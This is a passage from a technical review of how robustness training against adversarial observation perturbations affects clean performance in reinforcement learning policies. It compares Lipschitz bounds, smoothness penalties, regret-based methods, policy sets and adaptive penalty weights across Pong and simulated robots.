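| 5 | 1.1 / −20.2 | 1.4 / −18.9 | 4.6 / 13.6 | 4.2 / 17.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 / −19.4 | 3.0 / −16.9 | 9.0 / 17.8 | 6.9 / 19.5 |
| 20 | 6.1 / −18.7 | 7.6 / −9.3 | 16.6 / 20.0 | 12.4 / 20.2 |
| 60 | 24.7 / 1.2 | 15.3 / 1.3 | 34.8 / 20.6 | 28.0 / 20.6 |
| 100 | 42.4 / 14.8 | 17.4 / 8.9 | 47.0 / 20.4 | 42.5 / 20.2 |

The ordinary convolutional network scored 20.1 with a measured slope of 738. The Sandwich network with a bound of 20 scored the same and was about 60 times less steep, so most of the ordinary network's steepness did not help it in the game. No policy using spectral normalisation or AOL learned to win at a bound of 20 or less.

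Barbara and colleagues attribute these failures to loose bounds, which they argue confine training under spectral normalisation and AOL to a small set of very smooth networks, none of which plays well. The measured slopes support the claim that these networks are smoother than their stated bounds require, but not the claim that smoothness caused the defeats. A Sandwich policy with a slope of only 4.2 scored 17.5, so a slope that low is evidently enough to win at Pong, yet the spectrally normalised policy with a slope of 6.1 scored −18.7. Similarly, a spectrally normalised policy with a slope of 24.7 scored 1.2, while a policy with Cayley layers and a slope of 16.6 scored 20.0.

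Spectral normalisation also cannot have ruled out the good policies, at least in fully connected layers. Every matrix that a Cayley layer can produce has a spectral norm of 1, so a spectrally normalised layer can produce it too. More likely, training did not find those matrices. Gradients travel backwards through the same weights, so layers that shrink the forward signal also shrink the gradients. The training curves fit this explanation, since policies with spectral normalisation or AOL learned extremely slowly even at bounds of 60 and 100. The low measured slopes may then be a result of this failure, because a policy that has never learned to follow the puck need not react sharply to it.

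Over-smoothing remains a plausible explanation for the small losses in clean performance of the Sandwich policies with bounds of 10 and 5, though those with a bound of 5 may not have finished training. The researchers also measured how large an attack had to be before the policy lost the game. Under a gradient attack with a Euclidean limit, the ordinary network lost at a size of 19.5, the Sandwich network with a bound of 20 at 99, and the one with a bound of 10 only above 200. There was little reason to lower the bound to 5, since that network lost at 183. When the limit applied to each pixel instead, the ordinary network lost at 0.38 and the Sandwich network with a bound of 10 at 2.08, apparently in brightness steps out of 255.

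The attacks that beat the Sandwich policies under the Euclidean limit tried to make the opponent's paddle appear in the wrong place and to hide the puck. A good player has to react to the paddle and the puck, so a smoother policy could resist such attacks only by responding less to the game. However, all the Pong attacks searched for the largest change in the policy's output, and a learned attack might have succeeded with smaller perturbations.

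### When a smooth policy is close to optimal

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, prove that some tasks have a smooth policy close to the best one. They study teams of agents, such as traffic lights that share a road network, but the theorem also applies to a single agent. It assumes a finite set of actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and an environment that responds smoothly. Smoothly here means that if the same action is taken in two states s and s′, the rewards differ by at most L_r‖s − s′‖, and the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities sum to at most L_P‖s − s′‖.

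Under these assumptions, Q(s, a) changes with the state at a rate of at most

L_Q = L_r + γL_P/(1 − γ).

For any δ > 0, there is then a policy whose value is within 2δ/(1 − γ) of the optimum from every state, and whose action probabilities change at a rate of at most

|A| ln|A| L_Q/δ,

where |A| is the number of actions.

The policy in the proof chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(ηQ\*(s, a)), where η = ln|A|/δ. Since Q\* changes gradually with the state, so do the probabilities. Near a boundary, the policy mixes the two best actions, which loses little because they are almost equally good. One step of the published proof does not follow, but a standard bound repairs it. The policy loses at most ln|A|/η = δ per decision on average, and so at most δ/(1 − γ) in total, a tighter bound than the theorem's.

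A near-optimal policy can be smooth in this sense and still change too quickly to resist an attack. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and L_r = L_P = 1, L_Q is 10 and no return exceeds 10. For the theorem to guarantee a loss of at most 1, δ must be 0.05, which permits a rate of change of about 277. At that rate, the policy could go from always choosing one action to always choosing the other within a distance of 0.007, so an attack with a budget of 0.05 would easily reverse its choice. Bukharin and colleagues also bound the damage from an attack, but their bound is as loose as the one from 2020. For this policy, it guarantees a loss of at most 1 only if ε is below 0.00002.

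The assumption about next states is also strict. In a deterministic simulator, two nearby states usually lead to two different next states, each with probability 1. The total difference is then 2 however close the states are, so no finite L_P exists. The theorem therefore does not cover a pendulum that moves without randomness, although Bukharin and colleagues cite the pendulum as a smooth environment. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each next state makes L_P about 80, which raises L_Q in the example from 10 to about 720.

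They also discuss environments that are smooth almost everywhere. In the game Lunar Lander, the reward changes gradually during the flight and jumps only on landing or crashing, so they expect a preference for smooth policies to do little harm. The harm could be greater if much of the return depends on those few states, as it may in a landing task. For environments that are not smooth, they argue that the optimal policy is usually fragile, so a smoother policy may do better when disturbed. In their traffic experiments, a smoothness penalty kept rewards higher when car speeds changed, and policy networks with 128 or 256 hidden units withstood larger changes better than those with 32 or 64.

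### Tasks whose best controls jump

In other tasks, the best action should in theory jump from one extreme to the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) consider a state that changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, with the action a between −1 and +1. If b is the future reward gained per unit of action at a given moment, the best action maximises ba − c(a), where c(a) is the penalty for acting.

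If the reward has no penalty for acting, the best action is +1 when b is positive and −1 when b is negative. If the penalty is |a|, as for fuel use, the best action is 0 as long as b is between −1 and 1, and +1 or −1 otherwise. If the penalty is a², as for energy use, the best action is b/2 until it reaches a limit, so it changes smoothly with b. The same robot can therefore need a smooth policy or an abrupt one, depending on a single term of the reward. The pendulum of Barbara and colleagues has a torque penalty of only 0.001u², so it is very close to the case without a penalty.

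Seyde and colleagues took four learning algorithms and replaced the usual Gaussian policy with one that could choose only the minimum or maximum of each action. On simulated robots including a walker, a cheetah and a quadruped, the restricted policies generally performed as well as the Gaussian ones, which had mostly learned to use the extremes themselves. When a restricted policy learned by copying a Gaussian one, it did well on every task except Humanoid. The restriction did harm where the task penalized actions, as in balancing a pole on a cart. Swinging the pole up required full force, but holding it there required almost none, so the restricted policy kept incurring penalties for force it did not need.

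These results show that abrupt actions are sufficient on these tasks, not that they are necessary, so they don't imply a large loss from smoothing. Without an action cost, an action that misses the best one by e loses reward at the rate |b|e, and b is zero at the switching point. Suppose b grows in proportion to the distance from that point, and a smooth policy replaces the jump with a ramp. The largest errors then occur where |b| is smallest, and the total loss across the ramp is proportional to the square of its width, so halving the width cuts the loss to a quarter. A fairly steep ramp therefore loses almost no reward, as the pendulum result (−157 against −153) suggests.

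Abrupt policies were also less fragile than one might expect. When Seyde and colleagues added sensor noise, delays and dropped readings, the restricted and Gaussian policies lost about the same amount of performance. The researchers suggest that the robot's body smooths the motion, because a heavy limb hardly moves during one brief push in the wrong direction. Rewarding smoother actions made the walker and the quadruped only slightly more robust and could reduce the quadruped's performance. None of these disturbances was adversarial, though. An adversary can push the limb the same way at every step, so the effects would add up instead of partly cancelling as they do with random errors.

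### What feedback does to an error

The effect of repeated errors depends on whether the system tends to return to rest by itself. The simplest example has a single number x as its state, which should stay near zero:

x′ = ax − k(x + v) + w.

Here x′ is the next state, v is an observation error that an adversary chooses between −ε and ε, and w is random noise with variance 1. The policy's action is −k times the observation, so k is its slope. Without control, x shrinks if a is below 1 and grows if a is above 1.

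Rearranging gives x′ = (a − k)x − kv + w. Each false reading moves the state by up to kε, and a fraction |a − k| of that displacement survives to each later step. Together, the false readings can move the state by up to

kε/(1 − |a − k|).

Without an attack, the variance of x settles at 1/(1 − (a − k)²), which is lowest when k = a.

| System | Slope k | Largest shift under attack | Clean variance |
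|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, a = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9ε | 1.0 |
| Stable, a = 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.83ε | 1.2 |
| Stable, a = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5ε | 2.8 |
| Unstable, a = 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2ε | 1.0 |
| Unstable, a = 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.33ε | 1.2 |
| Unstable, a = 1.2 | 0.4 | 2ε | 2.8 |

A smoother policy loses clean performance in both systems, but it gains robustness only in the stable one. In the unstable system, cutting k from 1.2 to 0.4 reduces the effect of a false reading on the action by two thirds, but the weaker control corrects the resulting displacement more slowly, so the total damage rises. For slopes between a − 1 and a, the largest shift is kε/(k + 1 − a), which falls as k falls if a is below 1 and rises if a is above 1.

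This is a weakness of any method that measures robustness by how much an attack changes the action, as the smoothness penalty does. An upright pendulum and a hopping robot are both unstable, so their policies need a minimum slope even under attack. In the unstable example, a slope below 0.2 lets the state grow without limit, with or without an attack.

In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) analyse the trade-off for linear systems with any number of state variables. The controller minimises a weighted sum of squared states and squared actions. The adversary perturbs the state, on top of the random noise, and leaves the observations unchanged. To build the robust controller, they set no fixed limit on the size of the adversary's perturbations but penalise them in proportion to their square, so a lower penalty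 weight means a stronger adversary.

The clean loss depends on the square of the difference between the robust controller and the ordinary one. In the scalar example, where actions carry no penalty, the excess variance is (a − k)²/(1 − (a − k)²). Moving the slope 0.1 away from its best value raises the variance by 1 per cent, while moving it by 0.8 raises it by 178 per cent. In the general case, Lee and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the clean loss. Once the penalty on the adversary is large enough, both bounds are inversely proportional to its square, so doubling the penalty cuts the loss to about a quarter.

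The upper bound grows when the system is hard to control, meaning that actions only weakly influence some part of the state. One example is a system with a position and a velocity, where the action changes the velocity, which moves the position by a factor ρ. As ρ rose from 0.3 to 1.2, the gap between the ordinary and robust controllers narrowed steadily. The lower bound grows when disturbances have a strong, lasting effect on the system under its ordinary controller.

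Robustness to pushes can require a steeper policy, whereas a smoothness penalty encourages a flatter one. For a scalar system with a = 0.9 and equal weights on the squared state and the squared action, the equations of Lee and colleagues give a slope of 0.54 for the ordinary controller and 0.62 for a robust one that penalizes the adversary's pushes with a weight of 5. The robust controller's clean cost is about 1.4 per cent higher. It is also slightly more exposed to false readings, which can move the state by 0.86ε instead of 0.84ε. Their theorem therefore does not directly measure how much clean performance is lost by resisting false observations. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) comes closer by extending the analysis to controllers that receive incomplete, noisy measurements. It finds that poor control and poor measurement compound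 each other and worsen the trade-off.

### Smoothing only between neighbouring states

*L2C2* proposes local limits instead of a single bound, and smooths the policy only across the states of one transition. When the robot moves from s to s′, the method samples a test state from a box centred on s with s′ at one corner, and penalises the difference between the policy's action distributions at s and at the test state. If a joint reading changes by 0.02 during the step, the test state differs from s by at most 0.02 in that reading.

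The comparison method was CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), which penalises differences in action between successive states and between each state and a randomly disturbed copy of it. CAPS does not adapt the distance to the robot's movement. Each cell below gives the return on a task with noisy observations, then the average change in action from one step to the next.

| Task | No smoothing | CAPS | L2C2 |
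|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 650 / 0.084 | 240 / 0.026 | 694 / 0.075 |
| Reacher | 14.7 / 0.132 | −1.6 / 0.003 | 15.4 / 0.096 |
| Hopper | 1562 / 0.157 | 762 / 0.004 | 2092 / 0.174 |
| Ant | 2724 / 0.635 | 911 / 0.002 | 2763 / 0.531 |

CAPS reduced the policies for Reacher, Hopper and Ant to almost constant actions. On the swing-up task, its policy could not switch from swinging to balancing. This looks like severe over-smoothing, but it does not prove that CAPS must fail, because its settings came from a published implementation and were not tuned for these tasks. Training may also have got stuck early at a constant action, as may have happened with the small digit classifiers.

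L2C2 kept the return but did not smooth the policy much. Action changes fell by 11 to 27 per cent on three tasks and rose by 11 per cent on Hopper. L2C2 may have avoided over-smoothing partly because its penalty was weak.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka reached a similar conclusion in 2026 and traced the weakness to three faults. The original method gives the penalty more weight when the test state is close to s, but it measures closeness by the reading that has moved furthest relative to the size of the box. With 30 readings, the largest of 30 random draws averages 0.97 of the maximum, so nearly every test state counts as distant and receives little more than the minimum weight. The new version rescales the distance so that the average weight is about ten times the minimum.

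The original penalty also used the Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and cannot exceed 1. Suppose two Gaussian policies have a standard deviation of 0.1 and means that are 1 apart. Their squared Hellinger distance is 0.999996, so moving the means slightly closer barely changes the penalty. The new version uses a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 50 for these two policies and keeps growing as the means move apart.

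Finally, the original averaged the penalty over the states in a batch, whereas a Lipschitz bound concerns the worst case. The new version gives larger penalties more influence. If two states have penalties of 1 and 9, averaging gives them equal influence on the training step, while the new formula gives them 17 and 83 per cent of the influence.

The original penalty saturated, so it had little influence on large differences such as those an abrupt switch produces. This may have protected the switches that a task needed. With the changes to the distance measure and the averaging, the penalty acts most strongly on these switches. Kobayashi and Yamanaka's test on Ant is consistent with this. As they increased the strength of the new penalty, the motion became smoother and the return fell, though the robot could still walk at every setting. The original penalty had little effect on smoothness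 or return at any strength.

They trained 20 policies per method with each of two algorithms on three other tasks: balancing a double pendulum, Hopper with a higher cost for large actions, and a swimmer with 15 segments. When tested with noisy observations, the new version produced smoother actions than the original in all six combinations of task and algorithm, and higher returns in all but Hopper with one of the algorithms. Adding any one of the three changes to the original had little effect, and removing one from the new version made it much worse.

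They also trained a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to follow speed commands. Partway through training, the smoothed policy followed the commands less accurately than the ordinary one. By the end, their accuracy did not differ significantly, and the smoothed policy used less joint effort and energy. When the researchers removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, the robot fell over under the ordinary policy but stayed upright under the smoothed one. The loss in clean performance was temporary, and stopping training earlier would have made slow learning look like a permanent effect of smoothing.

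These experiments tested random noise and sudden commands, not adversarial attacks, and an attacker might exploit readings that the local penalty barely covers. L2C2 sizes the box for its penalty by how far each reading moves in one step, so it hardly smooths the policy's response to a reading that barely changes. An adversary with a budget of 0.075 per reading can still change that reading by the full 0.075.

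Another option is to smooth the critic and leave the policy free to change abruptly. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy on the lowest value that the critic gives to any state near the next one, and penalises the critic's slope to make the search for that value more reliable. In four training runs on each task, the method matched ordinary PPO's reward on a cart-and-pole task and exceeded it on Ant. It also did better on Ant with a lighter robot and rougher ground. It is unclear how much smoothing the critic helps in general. Kobayashi and Yamanaka suspect that it explains the good results of the original L2C2, which smoothed both the policy and the critic, but in the 2022 experiments the returns were about the same without critic smoothing.

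## Asking for less than full worst-case protection, 2023 to 2026

Lipschitz bounds, smoothness penalties and averaging over noise all restrict how a policy may respond to what it observes. Demanding less robustness during training may also reduce the loss of clean performance. A policy trained against the strongest possible attack is cautious in every episode, even when nobody attacks. Li and colleagues relaxed this requirement by having the adversary target the policy's action probabilities instead of its return. Other researchers have measured the damage differently, trained several policies for different attacks, or weakened the attack wherever it would make the task hopeless.

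### Counting lost reward instead of changed actions

*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023) defines regret as the value of a policy without an adversary minus the value of the same policy with one. In decision theory, regret usually means how much more the best available choice would have earned than the choice made. Under the paper's definition, a policy that never earns any reward has no regret, so low regret does not guarantee a good clean return.

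Finding the largest regret over all possible adversaries is impractical, so they minimise an approximation that adds up one step at a time. Let z be the observation, a the action the policy takes after it, and N(z) the set of true states that could lie behind it. The approximation C satisfies

C(z) = R(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, a) + γE[C(z′)],

where R is the reward and z′ the next observation. Suppose a car can speed up or hold its speed behind another vehicle. If the gap is as large as it looks, speeding up earns 1.0 and holding earns 0.7. If the gap is the smallest that the observation allows, they earn 0.2 and 0.6. Speeding up adds 0.8 to C and holding adds 0.1. If the later terms are equal, the car holds its speed and gives up 0.3 in clean reward to avoid a possible loss of 0.8.

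C compares the rewards of the same action in neighbouring states, regardless of which actions the policy would take there, so it does not directly limit how sharply the policy can switch. Minimising C steers the policy away from states where a small error would greatly reduce reward, and any clean return it loses by doing so is due to caution, not over-smoothing. However, the approximation calculates z′ as if the observation were true, so it leaves out the harm that a wrong action does by leading to a worse state later.

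In a small driving test, the share of attack attempts that changed a policy's action was a poor predictor of how far its score fell. The attacker chose when to strike, and every policy scored about 22 without an attack. Only 5 per cent of the attempts against RADIAL changed its action, but its score fell to 4.16. Belaire and colleagues also tested RAD-CHT, a version of their method that trains against a mixture of increasingly capable attackers. It still scored 20.1, although 60 per cent of the attempts changed its action.

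The main version for robots is RAD-PPO. The table gives clean returns, then the lower of the returns under two attacks. One attack searches for the perturbation that changes the action most, with a budget of 0.15. The other follows the gradient, with a budget of 5/255, or about 0.02.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | RADIAL | RAD-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2741 / 36 | 3737 / 2401 | 3473 / 2783 |
| HalfCheetah | 5566 / −27 | 4724 / 3911 | 4426 / 4022 |
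| Walker2d | 3635 / 680 | 5251 / 3480 | 4743 / 3922 |

RAD-PPO's clean return was 20 per cent lower than ordinary PPO's on HalfCheetah and no lower on the other two robots, although ordinary PPO did worse there than in several other studies. Compared with RADIAL, RAD-PPO's return was 6 to 10 per cent lower without an attack and 3 to 16 per cent higher under attack. The regret objective therefore improved robustness but somewhat reduced clean return, and these tests used only attacks that involve no learning. In the Atari game BankHeist, an adversary was trained to attack the policies by shifting the picture by several pixels. Without the attack, RAD-PPO scored 1340 and ordinary PPO 1350, a difference of less than 1 per cent. Under attack, RAD-PPO scored 1301 and ordinary PPO 680.

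For discrete actions, Belaire and colleagues found that minimising C alone could be needlessly cautious. They therefore let the system choose between the action with the highest value V and the action with the lowest C, picking the one with the higher V − βC. If the first action has V = 10 and C = 4, and the second has V = 9 and C = 1, the system picks the first when β is 0.2 (9.2 against 8.8) and the second when β is 0.5 (8.5 against 8.0). The designer sets β, which determines how much clean return the system will give up for each unit reduction in C.

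### Several policies instead of one

A single policy has to respond to a given observation in the same way whether or not somebody has tampered with it. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, avoid this compromise by training several policies and choosing among them during use. They define regret in the usual sense. Over T episodes, it is

Σₜ [J(π\*, νₜ) − J(πₜ, νₜ)],

where J is the expected return, νₜ the attack in episode t, πₜ the policy in use, and π\* the single policy that would have earned most over all T episodes.

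The set should contain only policies that no mixture of the others can match both with and without an attack. Suppose policy A earns 5000 without an attack and 500 under one, and policy B earns 3500 and 3000. Choosing between them by coin toss earns 4250 and 1750 on average. A third policy that earns 4000 and 1500 is worse than the coin toss on both counts, so it can be left out. One that earns 4500 and 2500 is worth keeping, because no mixture of A and B matches it on both. To find such policies, Liu and colleagues train a new policy together with an attacker. The attacker looks for the attack under which the new policy has the largest lead over the best existing one, which need not be the most harmful attack.

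During use, the system draws one policy at random for each episode, then adjusts the probabilities so that over many episodes it chooses better-performing policies more often. It divides the return by the probability of having chosen that policy, to compensate for trying some policies less often. With five equally likely policies and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a return of 0.8 counts as 0.8/0.2 = 4. At a learning rate of 0.05, the policy's weight grows by a factor of e^0.2, and its probability rises from 0.20 to about 0.23. A return of 0.3 would have raised it only to 0.21.

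The theory guarantees that, over T episodes, the average shortfall against the best of K policies is at most 2H√(K ln K/T), where H is the highest possible return. For five policies and 800 episodes, this bound is 20 per cent of H. In the experiments, the system reliably identified the best policy within 800 episodes. The table gives clean returns, then the lowest return under four attacks, two of which are learned.

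| Robot | PA-ATLA | WocaR | Five policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3449 / 1529 | 3616 / 2390 | 3652 / 2526 |
| Walker2d | 4178 / 2248 | 4156 / 2722 | 6319 / 5803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6289 / 3840 | 6032 / 4269 | 7095 / 4411 |
| Ant | 5469 / 2986 | 5596 / 3164 | 5769 / 4312 |

The set of policies did better than both rivals on every robot, with and without an attack. The comparison leaves out ordinary PPO, so it cannot show whether any loss of clean performance remained. It is also unclear how much choosing among policies helped. If the method used one policy in clean episodes and a much more cautious one under attack, its clean and attacked returns should differ widely. On Walker2d they differ by only 8 per cent, so the method may simply have learned a better way to walk. It took about twice as long to train as the rivals.

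The method also needs many episodes of feedback, and a real robot might not survive hundreds of trials with unsuitable policies. An attacker could change its behaviour after the system had adapted. Liu and colleagues tested this on Ant by switching a learned attack on and off, and the set of policies still earned more on average than any single policy. Three policies were enough to outperform the competing methods under the strongest attack, but some tasks would need far more. In one theoretical example with two states, two actions and H steps, any set of fewer than 2^H policies falls at least 0.25 short of the best return against some attack. Avoiding that shortfall over ten steps would take at least 1,024 policies.

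### Attacks that leave part of the reward

Schott and colleagues keep a single policy and limit the attacks it meets in training. The limit depends on how much reward an attack leaves within reach. An attack is α-reward-preserving for a state s and action a if

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α[Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)].

The three values are the best returns that a fully adapted policy could achieve under this attack, under the worst attack in the budget, and without an attack. At α = 0 every attack within the budget qualifies, and at α = 1 an attack qualifies only if it does not lower the best achievable return.

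When α = 0.6, a permitted attack on a narrow bridge, where the clean value is 10 and the worst attack reduces it to 0, must leave a value of at least 6. In open country, where the worst attack only reduces the value from 10 to 8, it must leave at least 9.2. A perturbation that would throw the agent off the bridge may be acceptable in the open, so the permitted attack strength varies from place to place.

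A neural network cannot compute these optimal values exactly. Schott and colleagues instead use a slowly updated copy of the policy and train a critic to predict its return for each attack strength. The method tries 40 strengths, starting from 0.3 and multiplying by 0.75 each time, and picks the largest one that leaves enough reward. If the critic predicts a return on the bridge of 3 at strength 0.3, 4 at 0.225, 5.5 at 0.169 and 6.5 at 0.127, the limit is 0.127.

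Training then draws the attack strength from an exponential distribution, with 99 per cent of draws below the limit. The average draw is only 22 per cent of the limit, or about 0.03 on the bridge, so most training attacks are much milder than the definition permits.

This approach could reduce over-smoothing where it does the most harm. It weakens the attack at forks where the wrong action is disastrous, so training puts less pressure on the policy to act the same way on both sides. WocaR instead strengthens its smoothness penalty in such states. But a real adversary has no reason to weaken its attack at these forks, and a policy trained only against weak attacks there may be least robust in the states where it most needs protection.

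The policy can still learn justified caution. Apart from a correction that shrinks with the budget, a safer action is preferable when its advantage under the worst attack exceeds α/(1 − α) times the clean return it gives up. At α = 0.6 this factor is 1.5, so a detour that gives up 2 in clean return is worthwhile only if it gains more than 3 in the worst case. Ordinary worst-case planning never took the path to the goal in their gridworld, but planning with α = 0.3 reached the goal.

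The evidence from neural networks is narrower because it covers only HalfCheetah. The policy trained for 20 million steps without attacks, then for 30 million more with them. Schott and colleagues plot the returns without giving numerical values. In the plots, the policy with α = 0.6 had a higher clean return than policies trained at a constant or uniformly random attack strength, and it also did better at every strength of the main attack. Policies trained at one strength did well mainly at that strength. All the test attacks used gradients or random directions, and a learned attack might have exploited the states in which the training attacks had been weak.

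### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The smoothness penalty has its own setting for how much robustness to demand, the weight λ. Researchers usually try several values and keep the best one fixed. Andam and colleagues, in work from September 2026, instead state how much return an attack may cost and let training find the weight. If G is the estimated loss under attack, J the current return and τ the tolerated fraction, the weight changes after each batch of experience to

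λ + ν(G − τ|J|),

or to zero if this is negative. The step size ν is small. With J = 100 and a tolerance of 20 per cent, an attack may cost 20. If G is 50 and ν is 0.001, the weight rises by 0.03. If G is 10, it falls by 0.01.

They cannot measure the loss under the strongest attack during training, so they compute G from the bounds on lost return. One version, RaC-SA, uses the corrected bound for the smoothness penalty, and another, RaC-Radial, uses the bound that adds RADIAL's term. Because these bounds are loose, keeping RaC-SA's G below 20 would require an average distance D of less than 0.001 when the discount factor is 0.99 and rewards are at most 1. A useful policy may never achieve this. The weight would then keep rising until it reached its cap, which Andam and colleagues chose by trial from 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. A record of the weight during training would show how often it reached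 the cap.

The table gives clean returns, then the lowest return under three types of learned attack.

| Robot | Fixed smoothness penalty | RaC-SA | RaC-Radial |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4903 / 3796 | 4983 / 4802 | 5903 / 3728 |
| Hopper | 3555 / 1129 | 2276 / 1074 | 2617 / 1487 |
| Walker2d | 6129 / 401 | 5763 / 3866 | 5585 / 4644 |

On Walker2d, RaC-Radial's clean return was 9 per cent lower than the fixed penalty's, but its return under attack was more than eleven times as high. On Hopper, it was the most robust of the eight methods, but its clean return was 26 per cent below the fixed penalty's. RaC-SA is the closest match to the fixed penalty because both penalise the same quantity. It did better than the fixed penalty on both measures on HalfCheetah and worse on both on Hopper, so the adjustable weight does not reliably improve results.

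If each episode is either attacked throughout or not at all, RaC-Radial has a higher average reward than the fixed-penalty method on Walker2d once attacks affect about 11 per cent of episodes. On Hopper the threshold is about 72 per cent.

The new methods differ from the fixed penalty in more than the weight. They also rescale the gradient of the robustness term to the same size as that of the return, and they apply the full perturbation budget from the start instead of raising it gradually. Either change could account for part of the difference in results.

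Andam and colleagues tested three tolerances, using only the Robust Sarsa attack. Each cell gives the attacked return.

| Robot and method | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RaC-SA | 4476 | 4435 | 4802 |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 888 | 4680 | 3769 |
| Hopper, RaC-SA | 1057 | 1226 | 610 |
| Hopper, RaC-Radial | 1396 | 1526 | 1151 |
| Walker2d, RaC-SA | 4858 | 4564 | 1679 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Radial | 4849 | 4783 | 3599 |

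A tolerance of 20 per cent gave the most consistent results. The strictest setting was not always the most robust, and it nearly ruined RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah. The comparison does not include clean returns for each setting, so it cannot show whether a looser tolerance reduces the loss of clean performance.

The tolerance also predicts the actual loss poorly. The attacked returns in the two tables show which setting produced each policy in the main comparison. RaC-SA's Walker2d policy had a tolerance of 10 per cent but lost 33 per cent of its return under the worst attack, while its HalfCheetah policy had a tolerance of 50 per cent and lost only 4 per cent. The best setting differed between robots, so the method still requires a search, but for a tolerance and a cap instead of a weight.

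None of these figures strictly measures how much clean return is lost to robustness training, because the study did not include ordinary PPO. For each method and robot, Andam and colleagues trained policies with many settings and kept those with good clean returns. They discarded the ones that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, ran the full set of attacks on the rest, and reported the policy that did best under attack. The table therefore compares the most robust policies they found rather than typical ones, and they may have left out a policy with a higher clean return that was only slightly less robust.

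They also report the interquartile mean, which hides occasional severe failures because it leaves out the best and worst quarters of the episodes. A robot that earned 5000 in 80 per cent of episodes and fell immediately in the others would have an ordinary mean of about 4000 but an interquartile mean of 5000.

### How the attack changes the result

On HalfCheetah, whether the results show a trade-off depends on the attack. RaC-Radial had a clean return of 5903 and a return of 4681 under the Robust Sarsa attack, compared with 5272 and 4614 for RADIAL with the fixed smoothness penalty. Judged by that attack alone, RaC-Radial was better on both measures, with no apparent trade-off. SA-RL, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the false observations directly, lowered the same RaC-Radial policy's return to 3728 but left the RADIAL policy at 4620, so the policy with the higher clean return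 was clearly less robust under this attack.

Comparisons between studies are less certain because each group trained its own policies and used different attacks. For the fixed smoothness penalty on Walker2d, the worst published attacked return was 2468 in 2020 and 401 in 2026. The 2020 policy, from Zhang and colleagues, had a clean return of 4912, and the 2026 policy had 6129. The 2020 attacked return of 2468 is for the version that searches for the worst observation with noisy gradient steps. The version with convex relaxation, which is closer to the one Andam and colleagues trained, had a worst attacked return of 2076.

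The averaging method may also explain some of the difference. The 2026 policy's returns under its worst attack had an interquartile mean of 401 and a standard deviation of 2097, so some episodes must have gone far better, and an ordinary mean could be well above 401.

Even so, the attacks probably explain much of the fall. In 2020, the penalty appeared to give robustness on Walker2d without lowering clean return, but that test included no adversary trained by reinforcement learning. The 2026 policy kept a high clean return but had little robustness against such adversaries, so its result doesn't show how much clean return a policy loses by becoming robust.

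Results for other methods vary in the same way. Belaire and colleagues' RADIAL policy for Walker2d earned 3895 under the search for the largest change of action, with a budget of 0.15, while Andam and colleagues' earned 543 under learned attacks with a budget of 0.05. For WocaR on Hopper, Liu and colleagues report a lowest return of 2390, while the better of Andam and colleagues' two WocaR versions earned 1151. Both studies used SA-RL, Robust Sarsa and a learned attack that chooses the direction in which to push the action, so even attacks of the same type can give very different results. Differences in the trained policies and in the effort put into each attack may both contribute. Andam and colleagues spent about 1,382 processor-hours attacking each method on each robot.

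The return a policy earns under a given attack is only an upper limit on what it would earn against the strongest adversary. Testing a policy against a particular set of attacks therefore cannot prove that it became robust without losing clean performance, because a stronger attack could still overturn that claim. Running the 2026 attacks on the policies from 2020 would show how much of the fall from 2468 to 401 came from the attacks and how much from the retraining.
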